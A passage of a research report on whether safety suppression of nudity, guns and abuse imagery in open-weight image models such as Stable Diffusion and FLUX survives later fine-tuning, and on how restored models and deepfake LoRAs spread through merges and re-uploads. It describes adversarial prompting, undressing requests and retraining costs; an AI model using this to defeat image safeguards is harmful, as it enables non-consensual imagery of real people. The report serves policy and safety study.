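W₀ stands for the original weights, ΔW_safe for the change that suppresses nudity, and ΔW_new for the change learned from the cartoons. Subtracting ΔW_new from the original weights made the model produce less nudity, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The subtraction should have had little effect on nudity if ΔW_new contained only a drawing style, so the cartoon LoRA apparently also learned to partly reverse the suppression.

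A test with five photographs of sneakers supports this. The team trained one LoRA on the suppressed model and another on the model without the suppression, then loaded each into the original model. The original model produced harmful pictures 62% of the time with the first LoRA and 32% with the second. So a LoRA trained on a suppressed model, even without harmful intent, may make an unsuppressed model produce more harmful pictures.

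When Kim and colleagues wrote the suppression into all of the weights and then trained a separate LoRA on Pokémon, the share of unsafe pictures stayed at about 9%. It rose to 14% when they fine-tuned all of the weights instead, and from 4% to 20% when both the suppression and the later training were LoRAs. The first result is somewhat reassuring for developers, because most hobbyists train LoRAs and that combination may be common. But the later training used only one set of pictures, with no people in it, so these results are limited evidence about other fine-tuning.

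### Four pictures of a dog

The comparison by Li and colleagues is closer to what a hobbyist might do. They suppressed one concept at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used the same four photographs to teach each model a particular dog, a subject that has little in common with a suppressed concept such as guns. They fine-tuned the models with DreamBooth, LoRA, and Custom Diffusion, which changes only a limited part of the network.

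The table gives the percentage of ordinary prompts that produced the suppressed concept. Forget-Me-Not weakens the network's attention to the forbidden words, SPM attaches a small add-on to the model, and Co-Erasing uses example pictures as well as text.

| Suppression method | Gun, before | Gun, after DreamBooth / LoRA / Custom Diffusion | Nudity, before | Nudity, after DreamBooth / LoRA / Custom Diffusion |
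|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 / 6 / 10 | 44 | 50 / 57 / 34 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 / 10 / 14 | 28 | 54 / 53 / 58 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 30 / 32 / 28 | 52 | 83 / 70 / 81 |
| SPM | 22 | 24 / 26 / 30 | 44 | 58 / 52 / 60 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 / 14 / 10 | 2 | 30 / 25 / 17 |

For guns, ESD had the largest increase, from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth. All the gun figures are multiples of 2%, consistent with 50 test pictures. If there were 50, ESD went from 1 picture with a gun to 12, which is hard to explain by chance, while UCE's increase from 8% to 10% was a single picture. Forget-Me-Not and SPM also changed little, but they had left so many guns before fine-tuning that there was less suppression to lose. ResAlign, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning, rose from 4% to 8% at most.

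Nudity returned more readily. With UCE, the most stable method in the celebrity test, the measured rate of nudity rose from 28% to between 53% and 58% after fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog, so UCE lost much of its effect. This fits the suggestion that a direct edit works best when a concept depends on one name. With Co-Erasing, which had almost eliminated nudity, the rate rose from 2% to as much as 30%. These figures overstate actual nudity both before and after fine-tuning, because the test also counts things like bare feet.

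Suppression of a third concept, the style of Van Gogh, was the most stable. Three of these methods had reduced the style to 2%, and it never exceeded 10% for any of the three after fine-tuning.

Tests with ordinary prompts can understate how much fine-tuning weakens suppression. Li and colleagues repeated the tests with prompts that a program had altered to get around the suppression. For nudity suppressed with Co-Erasing, these prompts succeeded 12% of the time before DreamBooth and 77% afterwards. For guns suppressed with ESD, the success rate rose from 20% to 51% under one such attack but fell from 47% to 24% under another. The success rate of a single attack is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of a concept has returned.

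### Attention heads that stay close to the original

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head extracts different information and produces its own output. The team first fine-tuned the original model, with no concepts suppressed, on ordinary subjects such as a cat, a backpack and a flower. They measured how much each head's output changed in direction and size, then ranked the heads by stability.

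They then fine-tuned suppressed models and compared the heads with those of the original model. For every suppression method they examined, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than those of 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning tends to preserve and reuse structures that are involved in drawing many kinds of picture. Most new training depends on a head that helps to draw dogs, cats and backpacks. If suppression has altered that head, later training on a dog may restore its usual behaviour, and with it the ability to draw guns. Suppression stored in heads that matter less for everyday pictures would be less likely to be undone in this way.

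The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a correlation. The stable heads might also end up closer to the original because suppression had changed them less. Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly while developing a remedy that leaves the stable heads untouched during suppression. With no heads protected, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. Protecting the 30 most stable heads limited it to 6%, but protecting either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads limited it to 4%.

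Which heads the team protected made no difference on ordinary prompts, but it did matter for hostile prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time after fine-tuning when the team protected the stable heads and about 40% otherwise. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10% and roughly 30%. Protecting the stable heads seems to have strengthened the initial suppression more than it prolonged it. Suppression may last longer when it is allowed to change less of the network, regardless of which part it changes.

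### Other methods and newer models

*SPQR*, the benchmark by Alam and colleagues, is broader than the other experiments. They applied eleven suppression methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless pictures, and scored how well each model's safety held up on prompts for explicit, violent and illegal content.

The scores are difficult to convert into rates of harmful pictures. The published formula is

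robustness = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the increase in harmful output after fine-tuning. No change should then give 0.5. But SalUn scores as high as 1.000, even though only 0.2% of its pictures were harmful before fine-tuning, and a drop from 0.2% to zero would give no more than 0.55. The printed formula therefore can't be the one behind the scores. They are still usable for ranking the methods, since a higher score means that more of the safety survived.

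After full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, RECE (0.980) and UCE (0.942) scored best. RECE builds on UCE, so this result matches the celebrity experiment, where direct edits also lasted best. ESD scored 0.684. AdvUnlearn scored 0.159, close to the lowest, even though it had resisted an automated prompt search well in the test on an everyday object, so training a model to withstand hostile prompts evidently doesn't make it withstand fine-tuning.

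The scores also depended on the type of fine-tuning. ESD's score rose from 0.684 under full fine-tuning to 0.950 with LoRA, and most methods did at least as well with LoRA, although UCE did worse. The training data sometimes had a larger effect. When Alam and colleagues used captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, ESD's average fell to 0.291 and UCE's to 0.571. A developer who tests a suppressed model only on English captions could easily miss this drop.

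Nearly all of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022. Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds in later models. Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated part of their work on version 2.1, where ESD-suppressed celebrities rose from 29% to 93% and UCE-suppressed ones stayed below 1%. Alam and colleagues tested a few methods on Stable Diffusion XL and on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3. ESD and UCE were both somewhat less durable on these models, but UCE remained more durable than ESD. ESD's score fell from 0.684 on version 1.5 to 0.603 on XL and 0.559 on version 3, while UCE's fell from 0.942 to 0.861 and 0.850.

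UCE suppresses concepts only weakly on newer models, so it is of little use there even if the suppression lasts. Ziv and Sharif gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, and 24% of its pictures contained explicit nudity. ESD cut this to 8%, but UCE only to 19%, and the difference was similar on FLUX.1 [dev]. UCE was designed for the cross-attention layers of a U-Net. The newer transformers don't have these layers, so UCE has to edit the layers that first take in the prompt instead.

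Many people now run distilled versions of these models, trained to finish a picture in about four denoising steps instead of dozens. Suppression works less well on them. In the same test, ESD left 15% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo explicit, nearly twice the share for the slower model. Ziv and Sharif also found that a small random change to the weights disturbed Turbo's predictions about twice as much as the slower model's. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so it might undo suppression more easily in the fast versions, though random changes only roughly approximate training on real pictures.

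## Suppressed releases in practice: the FLUX models

Black Forest Labs has used both data filtering and suppression in open-weight models. It reported no removal when it released FLUX.1 in August 2024. It reported considerable removal work for later models, including outside tests, but none of those tests covered a model fine-tuned after release. Chroma, the best-documented hobbyist attempt to restore an ability, started from FLUX.1, so it may not have undone a deliberate removal.

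### FLUX.1: no removal reported

Black Forest Labs (2024) launched FLUX.1 in three versions. It kept the strongest, [pro], on its own servers and those of its partners. It released the weights of [dev] for non-commercial use and the weights of [schnell], the fastest version, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people change the model, share it and sell what they build from it. The launch announcement covers image quality, architecture and funding, but not filtered data, suppression or safety tests.

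The company advertised that it had fine-tuned the models to "preserve the entire output diversity from pretraining". Taken literally, that is close to the opposite of suppressing a subject, though it may have meant only variety in style and composition.

The software company Unsloth's *FLUX.1 schnell* reproduces the [schnell] model card, which forbids using the model for "non-consensual nudity or illegal pornographic content" but reports no measure that would prevent such use.

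In its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which a Californian law requires, Black Forest Labs writes that it takes steps to filter the FLUX family's training data "for harmful and illegal content". The disclosure covers all the FLUX models together and doesn't define "harmful", so the company may have filtered FLUX.1's data for nudity, for illegal material only, or for something in between.

FLUX.1 [dev] could produce at least some explicit nudity, since Ziv and Sharif had something to suppress when they tried ESD and UCE on it. An ability can be weak for reasons unrelated to safety. The training set might contain few nudes, or captions that don't describe them, and later fine-tuning on attractive pictures of clothed people might weaken the ability further. Users would see badly drawn anatomy in any of these cases, or if the company had removed nudity on purpose.

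### Kontext: filtering, suppression and 21 checkpoints

Black Forest Labs joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection charity, on 26 March 2025. Membership gave it access to a list of more than 2.7 million hashes, which IWF (2025) describes as digital fingerprints of known abuse images and videos. A developer can compute the fingerprint of each training picture and discard any that match. This catches only pictures already on the list, and it does not remove lawful pictures of adults and children that a model could combine into new abuse images.

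The company's next open-weight model was FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], which edits an uploaded picture according to a written instruction. NVIDIA (2025) gives its release date as 29 May 2025. If an editing model will remove clothes from a picture, a person who wants to make NCII of a classmate needs only one photograph and no longer has to train a LoRA on the classmate's face.

Kontext is the first FLUX model for which Black Forest Labs reported specific removals. In the company's account, which NVIDIA reproduces, it took these steps:

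- It filtered the pre-training data, the large collection from which the model learns most of what it knows, for "multiple categories" of NSFW content.
- It worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM from the post-training data, the smaller sets it used for later fine-tuning.
- It then ran several rounds of targeted fine-tuning to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts", so that the model would resist both written requests and requests to alter an uploaded picture.

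The last step is suppression, but the company doesn't name its method. The omission matters because ESD and UCE behaved very differently under later fine-tuning, and nobody outside the company can tell which of them, if either, the FLUX models resemble.

Outside testers tried to get CSAM and NCII out of 21 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), using text alone and text with uploaded pictures. Fewer than 21 were checkpoints of the open model, because the total included some of [pro], which the company never released for download. A final outside test covered the two versions the company proposed to release. The reported results were "very high resilience" for both, and higher resilience for [dev] than for similar open-weight models. They didn't include rates, the number of prompts, or the names of the testers or rival models.

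If Black Forest Labs built Kontext on FLUX.1's weights, Kontext's pre-training filter presumably applies to FLUX.1 as well. The company's description does not make clear whether it did.

Kontext [dev] also came with external filters. Its licence requires users to run filters or review pictures by hand, and the company wrote that it might approach "known deployers" at random to check. These checks could work on a business with a website, but a person running the model at home isn't a known deployer and can leave the filter out, just as Stable Diffusion 1's users could switch off the safety checker.

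### FLUX.2 and its small versions

FLUX.2 [dev] followed on 25 November 2025. Black Forest Labs' card for it, republished in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev*, describes much the same procedure with some additions. The company now worked with the IWF to screen the pre-training data, from which the model learns the most, for known CSAM. Testers also tried attacks that used several uploaded pictures at once. After further safety fine-tuning, a final outside evaluation used about 2,800 prompts, some of them on rival models. Black Forest Labs again reported that the model showed "high resilience", but gave no rate.

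Black Forest Labs' own page, *FLUX.2-dev*, requires people to fill out a form like the one for FLUX.1 [dev] before they can download the weights. Unsloth posted an unmodified copy expressly so that people could skip the form. The copy has the same suppression as the original because the suppression is in the weights.

The [klein] models came out in about January 2026, judging by the age of the files in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B*. The four models come in two sizes, 4 and 9 billion parameters, with a base version and a faster distilled version of each. The company reports using the same data filters and rounds of targeted fine-tuning for them as for [dev].

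The small models are the more important test of whether the removals last, because far more people have the hardware to fine-tune them. The main weight file of FLUX.2 [dev] is 64.4 gigabytes, too big for a home graphics card unless compressed, while the 4-billion-parameter base model runs in about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory. Black Forest Labs calls the smaller model "ideal for fine-tuning, LoRA training, research, and custom pipelines" on its page, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, which shows 229,349 downloads in one month.

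That model also has the lightest conditions. The licence for the 9-billion-parameter versions requires filters or manual review, while Black Forest Labs only encourages them for the 4-billion-parameter versions, which it released under Apache 2.0. The card lists NCII among the forbidden uses but also states that nothing on it restricts or modifies the licence, so it is doubtful that the list binds anyone. The smallest FLUX.2 models therefore rely almost entirely on safeguards in the weights to prevent misuse by home users.

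Black Forest Labs placed its newer model, FLUX 3, on the European market on 16 July 2026. The company's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a summary required by EU law, describes a training set of more than a billion images as "safety-filtered" but doesn't name the categories removed. The small open-weight version, FLUX 3 Image Klein, dates from 15 October 2026. The company designed a compressed build of it to run on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, so even more people can run it at home.

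### What the February 2026 figures measure

The only detailed test figures for these models come from Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (24 February 2026), a post about the five open-weight FLUX.2 models. It reports that post-training mitigations reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, and that the released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models.

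Cinder, an outside firm, ran the tests for Black Forest Labs. It asked for forbidden images directly, hid the request in a harmless context, disguised it with odd spelling, or tried to assemble the image from innocent parts. In the tests with uploaded pictures, Cinder asked the models to undress someone, make a person look younger, or merge people from several pictures into one scene.

A "vulnerability" here seems to mean a prompt that got the model to produce a forbidden image, as judged by human labellers. For NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. For CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity and other sexual features. A nude picture of an imaginary adult would apparently count as neither, so the results don't show how well the models draw ordinary adult nudity, which is what most interested hobbyists want from them. The results do cover the abuse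 the company was trying to prevent, which is arguably more useful than a general nudity score.

The company reported both headline results as relative reductions and did not publish the underlying rates. If an early checkpoint produced a forbidden image for 40% of the prompts, a 77% reduction would leave 9.2% and a 98% reduction would leave 0.8%. If the early rate was 4%, the same reductions would leave 0.92% and 0.08%. The chart of rival models also lacks absolute rates, because it shows every rate relative to that of the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0.

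The sample is also hard to interpret. The company gives a total of about 3,800 prompts, apparently for the whole evaluation. If Cinder divided them evenly among ten models, each would have received 380, and a model with a 1% failure rate would have produced about four forbidden images. Cinder ran only the text tests on models that can't edit pictures, so some comparisons are between models tested with different attacks. These problems are probably too small to reverse a tenfold difference, but they make its exact size uncertain.

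Black Forest Labs had already filtered nude and pornographic material out of the pre-training data, but the earlier checkpoints still produced forbidden images, which later training reduced by 77% to 98%. So the filter had left a good part of the ability in place, and much of the released models' measured safety came from suppression. In the laboratory, later fine-tuning often undid suppression, even when nobody meant to undo it.

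Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, all before release. The post's phrase "before, during, and after fine-tuning" refers to Black Forest Labs' own safety training, and no model in the evaluation had been fine-tuned by an outsider. The company acknowledges that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or LoRAs. It expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than other developers', and to raise the expertise, data and computing power an attacker needs.

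That expectation may be right, but the published experiments give it only mixed support. The filtered model that Friedrich and colleagues tested lost much of its advantage after harmless fine-tuning, but it had no suppression. FLUX.2 has both filtering and suppression, which together might last longer than either alone.

### Chroma rebuilds FLUX.1

Chroma is a new base model that a developer known as lodestones made from FLUX.1 [schnell]. In the model card for an unfinished version, lodestones promises that Chroma will be "fully uncensored, reintroducing missing anatomical concepts". Like [schnell], Chroma has an Apache 2.0 licence. This may explain why lodestones chose [schnell] over [dev], whose licence rules out commercial use.

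The project began by making the model smaller. About 3.3 billion of FLUX.1's 12 billion parameters did little except supply the network with the image's noise level. They also received a summary of the prompt, but the output barely changed when lodestones set it to zero. A replacement with 250 million parameters took one day to train on a single consumer graphics card and brought the total down to 8.9 billion.

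Retraining the rest of the model was the expensive part. lodestones selected 5 million training pictures from 20 million, including photographs, anime, furry art (drawings of animal characters with human traits) and other artwork. According to the unfinished version's model card, the training was still going on and had already used more than 6,000 hours on H100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor. That is 250 days on one processor, or about a month on eight. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, it would cost $15,000.

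*Chroma1-Base*, the finished base model, is version 48. In its card, lodestones thanks an anonymous donor who paid for the training and data collection. Both cards are dated 2025, with no month, so the rebuilding was finished at most 17 months after FLUX.1's release, and probably sooner.

These figures are far above the 16 minutes of fine-tuning in the laboratory test by Creţu and colleagues. But besides restoring anatomy, lodestones wanted a general model that could handle many styles and serve as a starting point for other people's fine-tunes. Restoring one ability at modest quality would take less than the six thousand hours this broad retraining took.

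The evidence that Chroma succeeded is mostly indirect. lodestones warns that the finished model has no safety filter and might generate explicit content, and the model's page shows 43,404 downloads in a month. The finished model's card still listed a promised technical report as "forthcoming". Nobody seems to have published a test comparing anatomy in images from Chroma and [schnell] using the same prompts. Training on 5 million pictures chosen partly to improve anatomy very likely did improve it, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

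A before-and-after test would also need careful interpretation, because lodestones changed more than the training pictures. FLUX.1 pads short prompts to a fixed length with blank symbols, and according to lodestones, the model paid so much attention to these that the actual words had too little influence. Chroma ignores all but one of them. It was also trained more on very noisy and nearly clean pictures, which FLUX.1's training had rarely used. Either change could improve how the model draws bodies, along with everything else.

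Chroma shows that a hobbyist with a donor can retrain a 12-billion-parameter model thoroughly enough to produce a new base model. Whether it also shows a community undoing a deliberate removal depends on facts about FLUX.1's training data that Black Forest Labs hasn't published. The company reported no filtering or suppression when it released [schnell], and lodestones's word "missing" describes what the model lacked but isn't evidence of why.

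### Small adapters for FLUX.1 and FLUX.2

Most people who want one extra ability from a FLUX model can train or download a LoRA, which costs much less than retraining the model as Chroma did. A LoRA also needs far fewer pictures, but it may add only a single pose, body part or person, and users have to load it each time. Chroma changed the model itself, so anyone who builds on it gets the restored anatomy automatically.

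Such adapters appeared within about nine months of FLUX.1's launch. Hawkins and colleagues identified 208 Flux derivatives as sexual by their names. All of these must belong to FLUX.1, since it was the only generation when they published their survey in May 2025. Some may be full fine-tunes, although the Civitai part of the survey counted only LoRAs. FLUX.1 [dev] was a popular starting point by then. They report that it had 1.1 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with more than 3 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

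*From Celebrities to Anyone* (June 2026) provides a more recent count from 4chan, an anonymous message board where some users share tools for making fake nudes of real people. Flux was the base model for 29.5% of the LoRAs shared there, second to Stable Diffusion XL at 35.9%. The study found 864 LoRAs that targeted a particular person, 59.6% of the total, which implies about 1,450 LoRAs in all, roughly 430 of them for Flux.

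Most of the 1,450 adapters teach a model somebody's face, so they restore nothing that a developer removed. The other 40% or so cover particular scenes or types of people, and some of these may enable a model to generate nudity. The figures show that people who make NCII use Flux models heavily, but not how many of the Flux adapters were made to restore a capability the developer removed.

They also don't separate FLUX.1 from FLUX.2, so we have no good count of adapters for the models with documented suppression. A comparison of the two would matter most. If adapters that restore nudity were as common and as good for FLUX.2 [klein] as for FLUX.1, the added safeguards would have done little against deliberate fine-tuning. If they were rare or poor, the safeguards might be working, or hobbyists might be content with FLUX.1, Chroma and Stable Diffusion XL, as they were with Stable Diffusion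 1.5 when version 2 came out.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Black Forest Labs releases FLUX.1 [dev] and [schnell] | The company reports no filtering, suppression or safety testing |
| 26 March 2025 | The company joins the IWF | It gains access to more than 2.7 million fingerprints of known abuse material |
| By May 2025 | Hobbyists have published at least 208 Flux derivatives with sexual names | FLUX.1 only, with no test of what the derivatives can draw |
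| 29 May 2025 | FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], by NVIDIA's date | Deliberate removal through filtering and suppression, and outside tests without published rates |
| 2025, month not given | lodestones finishes Chroma1-Base | More than 6,000 H100 hours before completion, and no independent test of the restored anatomy |
| 25 November 2025 | FLUX.2 [dev] | Deliberate removal, with a final outside test of about 2,800 prompts |
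| About January 2026 | The four FLUX.2 [klein] models | The same safeguards, in models small enough for hobbyists to fine-tune |
| 24 February 2026 | The company publishes Cinder's results | 77% to 98% fewer vulnerabilities than earlier checkpoints, with no test after outside fine-tuning |
| June 2026 | A study of 4chan finds that 29.5% of shared LoRAs are for Flux | No separate figure for FLUX.2 |
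| 15 October 2026 | FLUX 3 Image Klein | The February results don't cover it |

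## How restored versions spread: adapters, merges and hosting sites

Only one person has to train a removed ability back into a model, because everyone else can download the result. Other hobbyists then build new models on it, so the ability also reaches people who wanted those models for something else, and copies survive when a site deletes the original. Hosting rules can make such files harder to find, but there is little evidence that they can remove copies that have already spread.

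### One maker bears the cost

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a hobbyist spends 40 hours collecting pictures, training a restored model and testing it, and each user then needs five minutes to download and install it. The table divides the hobbyist's time among the users. Its two middle rows use real average download counts from Civitai. The models of celebrities that Hawkins and colleagues counted averaged about 433 downloads, and *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found an average of 1,549 for models made for purposes that hosting sites restrict.

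| Downloads | Hobbyist's time per download | Total time per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 40 hours 5 minutes |
| 433 | 5.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| 1,549 | 1.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1.4 seconds | about 5 minutes |

Users don't spend even this share of the time, because the hobbyist has already spent the 40 hours. If a better safeguard made restoration ten times harder, the hobbyist would need 400 hours, but each user would still need five minutes. The safeguard protects people only if it deters everyone able to do the work and willing to share the result. A high price doesn't deter everyone, since Chroma's maker found a donor to pay for more than 6,000 hours of processor time.

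Most makers don't seem to do it for money. Users can tip uploaders on Civitai, but Hawkins and colleagues put total tips for all 34,439 celebrity models at roughly $1,500, or about 4 cents per model. A few people run it as a business. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models to one operation that trained models to order and displayed 914 completed commissions.

How many people one training run can serve depends on what it adds. A LoRA of one actress is useful only to people who want pictures of her, and depicting someone else requires another LoRA. The ability to draw naked bodies is useful for pictures of anyone, so it is more likely to be restored once and then widely used.

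### How an ability passes down a family

A merge averages the weights of two models, so it can carry an ability into a model that someone made for a different purpose. Call the base model's weights θ₀. One hobbyist's training adds a change r, which restores nudity, and another's adds a change p, which improves portraits. Merging the two derivatives gives

θ_new = θ₀ + λr + (1 − λ)p

With λ = 0.5, the merged model contains half of the restoring change r. If someone merges it equally with a third derivative model that lacks r, a quarter is left, and after another such merge, an eighth. The ability may not shrink at the same rate, since a model with half of r might draw nudity almost as well as one with all of it, or hardly at all.

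Merging does not dilute the change if both parents contain it, because λr + (1 − λ)r = r. So once a restored model becomes a popular starting point, hobbyists can merge its descendants with one another indefinitely without losing the change they share. Someone who downloads the latest merge to make portraits also gets the restored ability.

Adapters spread an ability less directly. A LoRA generally works best on the model its maker trained it for. If that model is itself a derivative, a user who wants the LoRA has a reason to download the derivative, and so gets everything the derivative can draw. Among the models in Wang and colleagues' survey that named their base, 57% started from one of two derivatives of Stable Diffusion XL. Hosting sites now list both as base models in their own right. A safeguard in XL's original weights would have had to survive the making of those two derivatives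 to affect any model built on them. The figure doesn't show that anyone undid a removal, because Stability AI never documented one for XL.

An adapter can also affect more of a model's output than the subject it was trained on. Kim and colleagues trained a sneaker LoRA on a suppressed model, and applying it to an unsuppressed model made that model more harmful, even though a user would have wanted it only to generate sneakers.

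### What family trees show

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of how models descend from one another. It uses the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from, to link models to the ones they were built from. FLUX.1 [dev] had more models built directly from it than any other model on the site. Some families reached almost 40 generations, though that figure covers all kinds of models, not only image models.

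Licence terms and documentation tend to get lost as models are modified and shared again. In 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, the licence differed 15% of the time. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and some violated the parent's terms. Some of the dropped licences forbid sexual uses. The derived model's description was also about half as long as its parent's. Someone who downloads a model several generations later may therefore see neither the original conditions nor any description of what earlier versions could generate.

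The trees can't show whether a model inherited an ability, because Laufer and colleagues compared models' descriptions and labels, not their weights or outputs. A "family resemblance" in their results means similar text. They left merges and adapters out of that comparison and did not analyse image models separately. They could link a model to its parent only if the uploader had recorded the parent, and *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked this information. Many image derivatives are on Civitai, which Laufer and colleagues didn't cover.

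Merges are probably important despite their small number, because a few files can reach many people. Laufer and colleagues found them to be much rarer than other kinds of derivative, and Wang and colleagues could identify only 211 among 23,163 models whose method they could determine. Yet Akiba and colleagues reported that merges were for some time the most popular Stable Diffusion models. Uploaders also don't always disclose that a model is a merge. None of these studies measured how much of a restored ability remains at each generation of descendants. A fairly simple experiment could do so by giving a restored model and its known descendants the same prompts.

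### Models of real people

To measure how one kind of adapter spread, Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's public records to collect every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's opening in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, 80% of them LoRAs, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of the models in the last month of that period.

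The tag is misleading in some cases. More than 1,000 of the models had tags for Instagram, and one targeted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. In the team's second sample, the hand-labelled Stable Diffusion and Flux derivatives, 96% of the deepfake models targeted women.

Many uploaders wrote that they had trained these models on as few as 20 pictures, though some of the most popular models used around 200. Hawkins and colleagues also give a training time of 15 minutes on hardware with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, but that figure comes from the title of an online tutorial rather than a test.

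A small group of accounts uploaded many of the models. Half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded only one model, while a single account had uploaded 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when FLUX.1 came out. In December, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRAs in the team's Civitai sample targeted a real person.

These models show how quickly hobbyists train and share small add-ons once a good base model is available, though they don't restore a removed ability. The figures don't measure how many of the add-ons people used for sexual images, and Hawkins and colleagues generated no images for ethical reasons.

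### Models made for restricted purposes

Wang and colleagues looked at more sites and more kinds of content. They read the rules of seven hosting sites and listed everything that at least one of them bans or restricts. They then searched those sites and an archive for 99 related keywords and had GPT-5, a language model, judge each result's purpose from its description. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947 image models advertised for a banned or restricted purpose. Two people checked a sample of 500 classifications and found that 90% were correct.

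That total counts every version of a model, and every copy on another site, separately, so the number of distinct models is lower. It may also leave some models out, because a keyword search misses those with innocent names. "Restricted" covers a lot of lawful material. Sexual content accounts for 76% of the models, and 38% infringe intellectual property, typically by drawing a company's cartoon characters (a model can be in both groups). About 95% of the models were LoRAs.

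Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of these specialised models and to 18 base models, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own subject, or 3.49 when the prompts included the special words their makers recommended. So the base models could already produce much of this content, and many of the add-ons probably improved an existing ability or made it more reliable.

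Models are often copied between sites. Hosting sites had copied 41% of the surveyed models from elsewhere, and makers had linked to copies on other sites in the descriptions of 9%, though these groups may overlap. The archive, which publishes no content rules, listed 8,318 models, all copied from other sites. Civitai had already removed 997 of these, or 12% of the archive's listings and about 4% of all surveyed models.

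Two companies offered 3,930 of the models through their own servers, so customers could use them without a download, a graphics card or any knowledge of LoRAs. Wang and colleagues also found 1,102 software projects on GitHub that referred to models in the survey. They judged only 15 of these projects to be designed for harmful services, and most of the projects they could classify were general tools for making images or training models. Some users of these tools may have received a sexual model as part of something they installed for another purpose.

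### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

Until May 2025, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them if the sample pictures on the model's page were innocent. It then banned the models too. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, and predicted that the ban would hamper the making of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily".

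According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under the ban. Civitai had given uploaders some notice, and hobbyists used that time to organise an effort to save the models. By July, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face under generic names, so users couldn't find them by searching for the person and needed a separate index.

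Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent but was slow to enforce this rule. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025 that one model of a teenage-looking actress had been online for almost five months. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the main uploaders. Most of the LoRAs Transformer discussed were meant for use with particular pornographic image models.

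Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard for moderators to notice. But with so few accounts involved, a determined hosting site could remove most of the files fairly quickly.

Hugging Face's moderation still had large gaps in 2026. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) found that only 3% of the browser-based tools they audited on the site checked finished pictures for forbidden content. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models undressed an AI-generated person when given one plain request. The team then posted its own image-editing tools, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week, these tools received 1,081 different requests,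 73% of them sexual, although nothing about the tools advertised that use.

Unlike re-uploaded LoRAs, these hosted tools require no installation, which makes them a worse problem in one respect. The findings attracted official attention. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) posted a letter asking Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools before they went public. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that France's High Commissioner for Childhood had referred the matter to the European Commission. The European Parliament had approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June, but the ban is planned to start on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to see its effect on hosting.

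Finding the tools doesn't seem to be the obstacle to removing them. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically detects tools on Hugging Face that can make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Hosting sites have also done better at removing models when they tried. Hawkins and colleagues found no Civitai models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, which the site screens for and removes.

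### Does moderation still help?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that precautions are still worthwhile because extra steps put off unskilled users. They reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's precautions are pointless once another has released an unsafe model. The opposite view is that a ban only moves the files elsewhere, and the archive is good evidence for that view.

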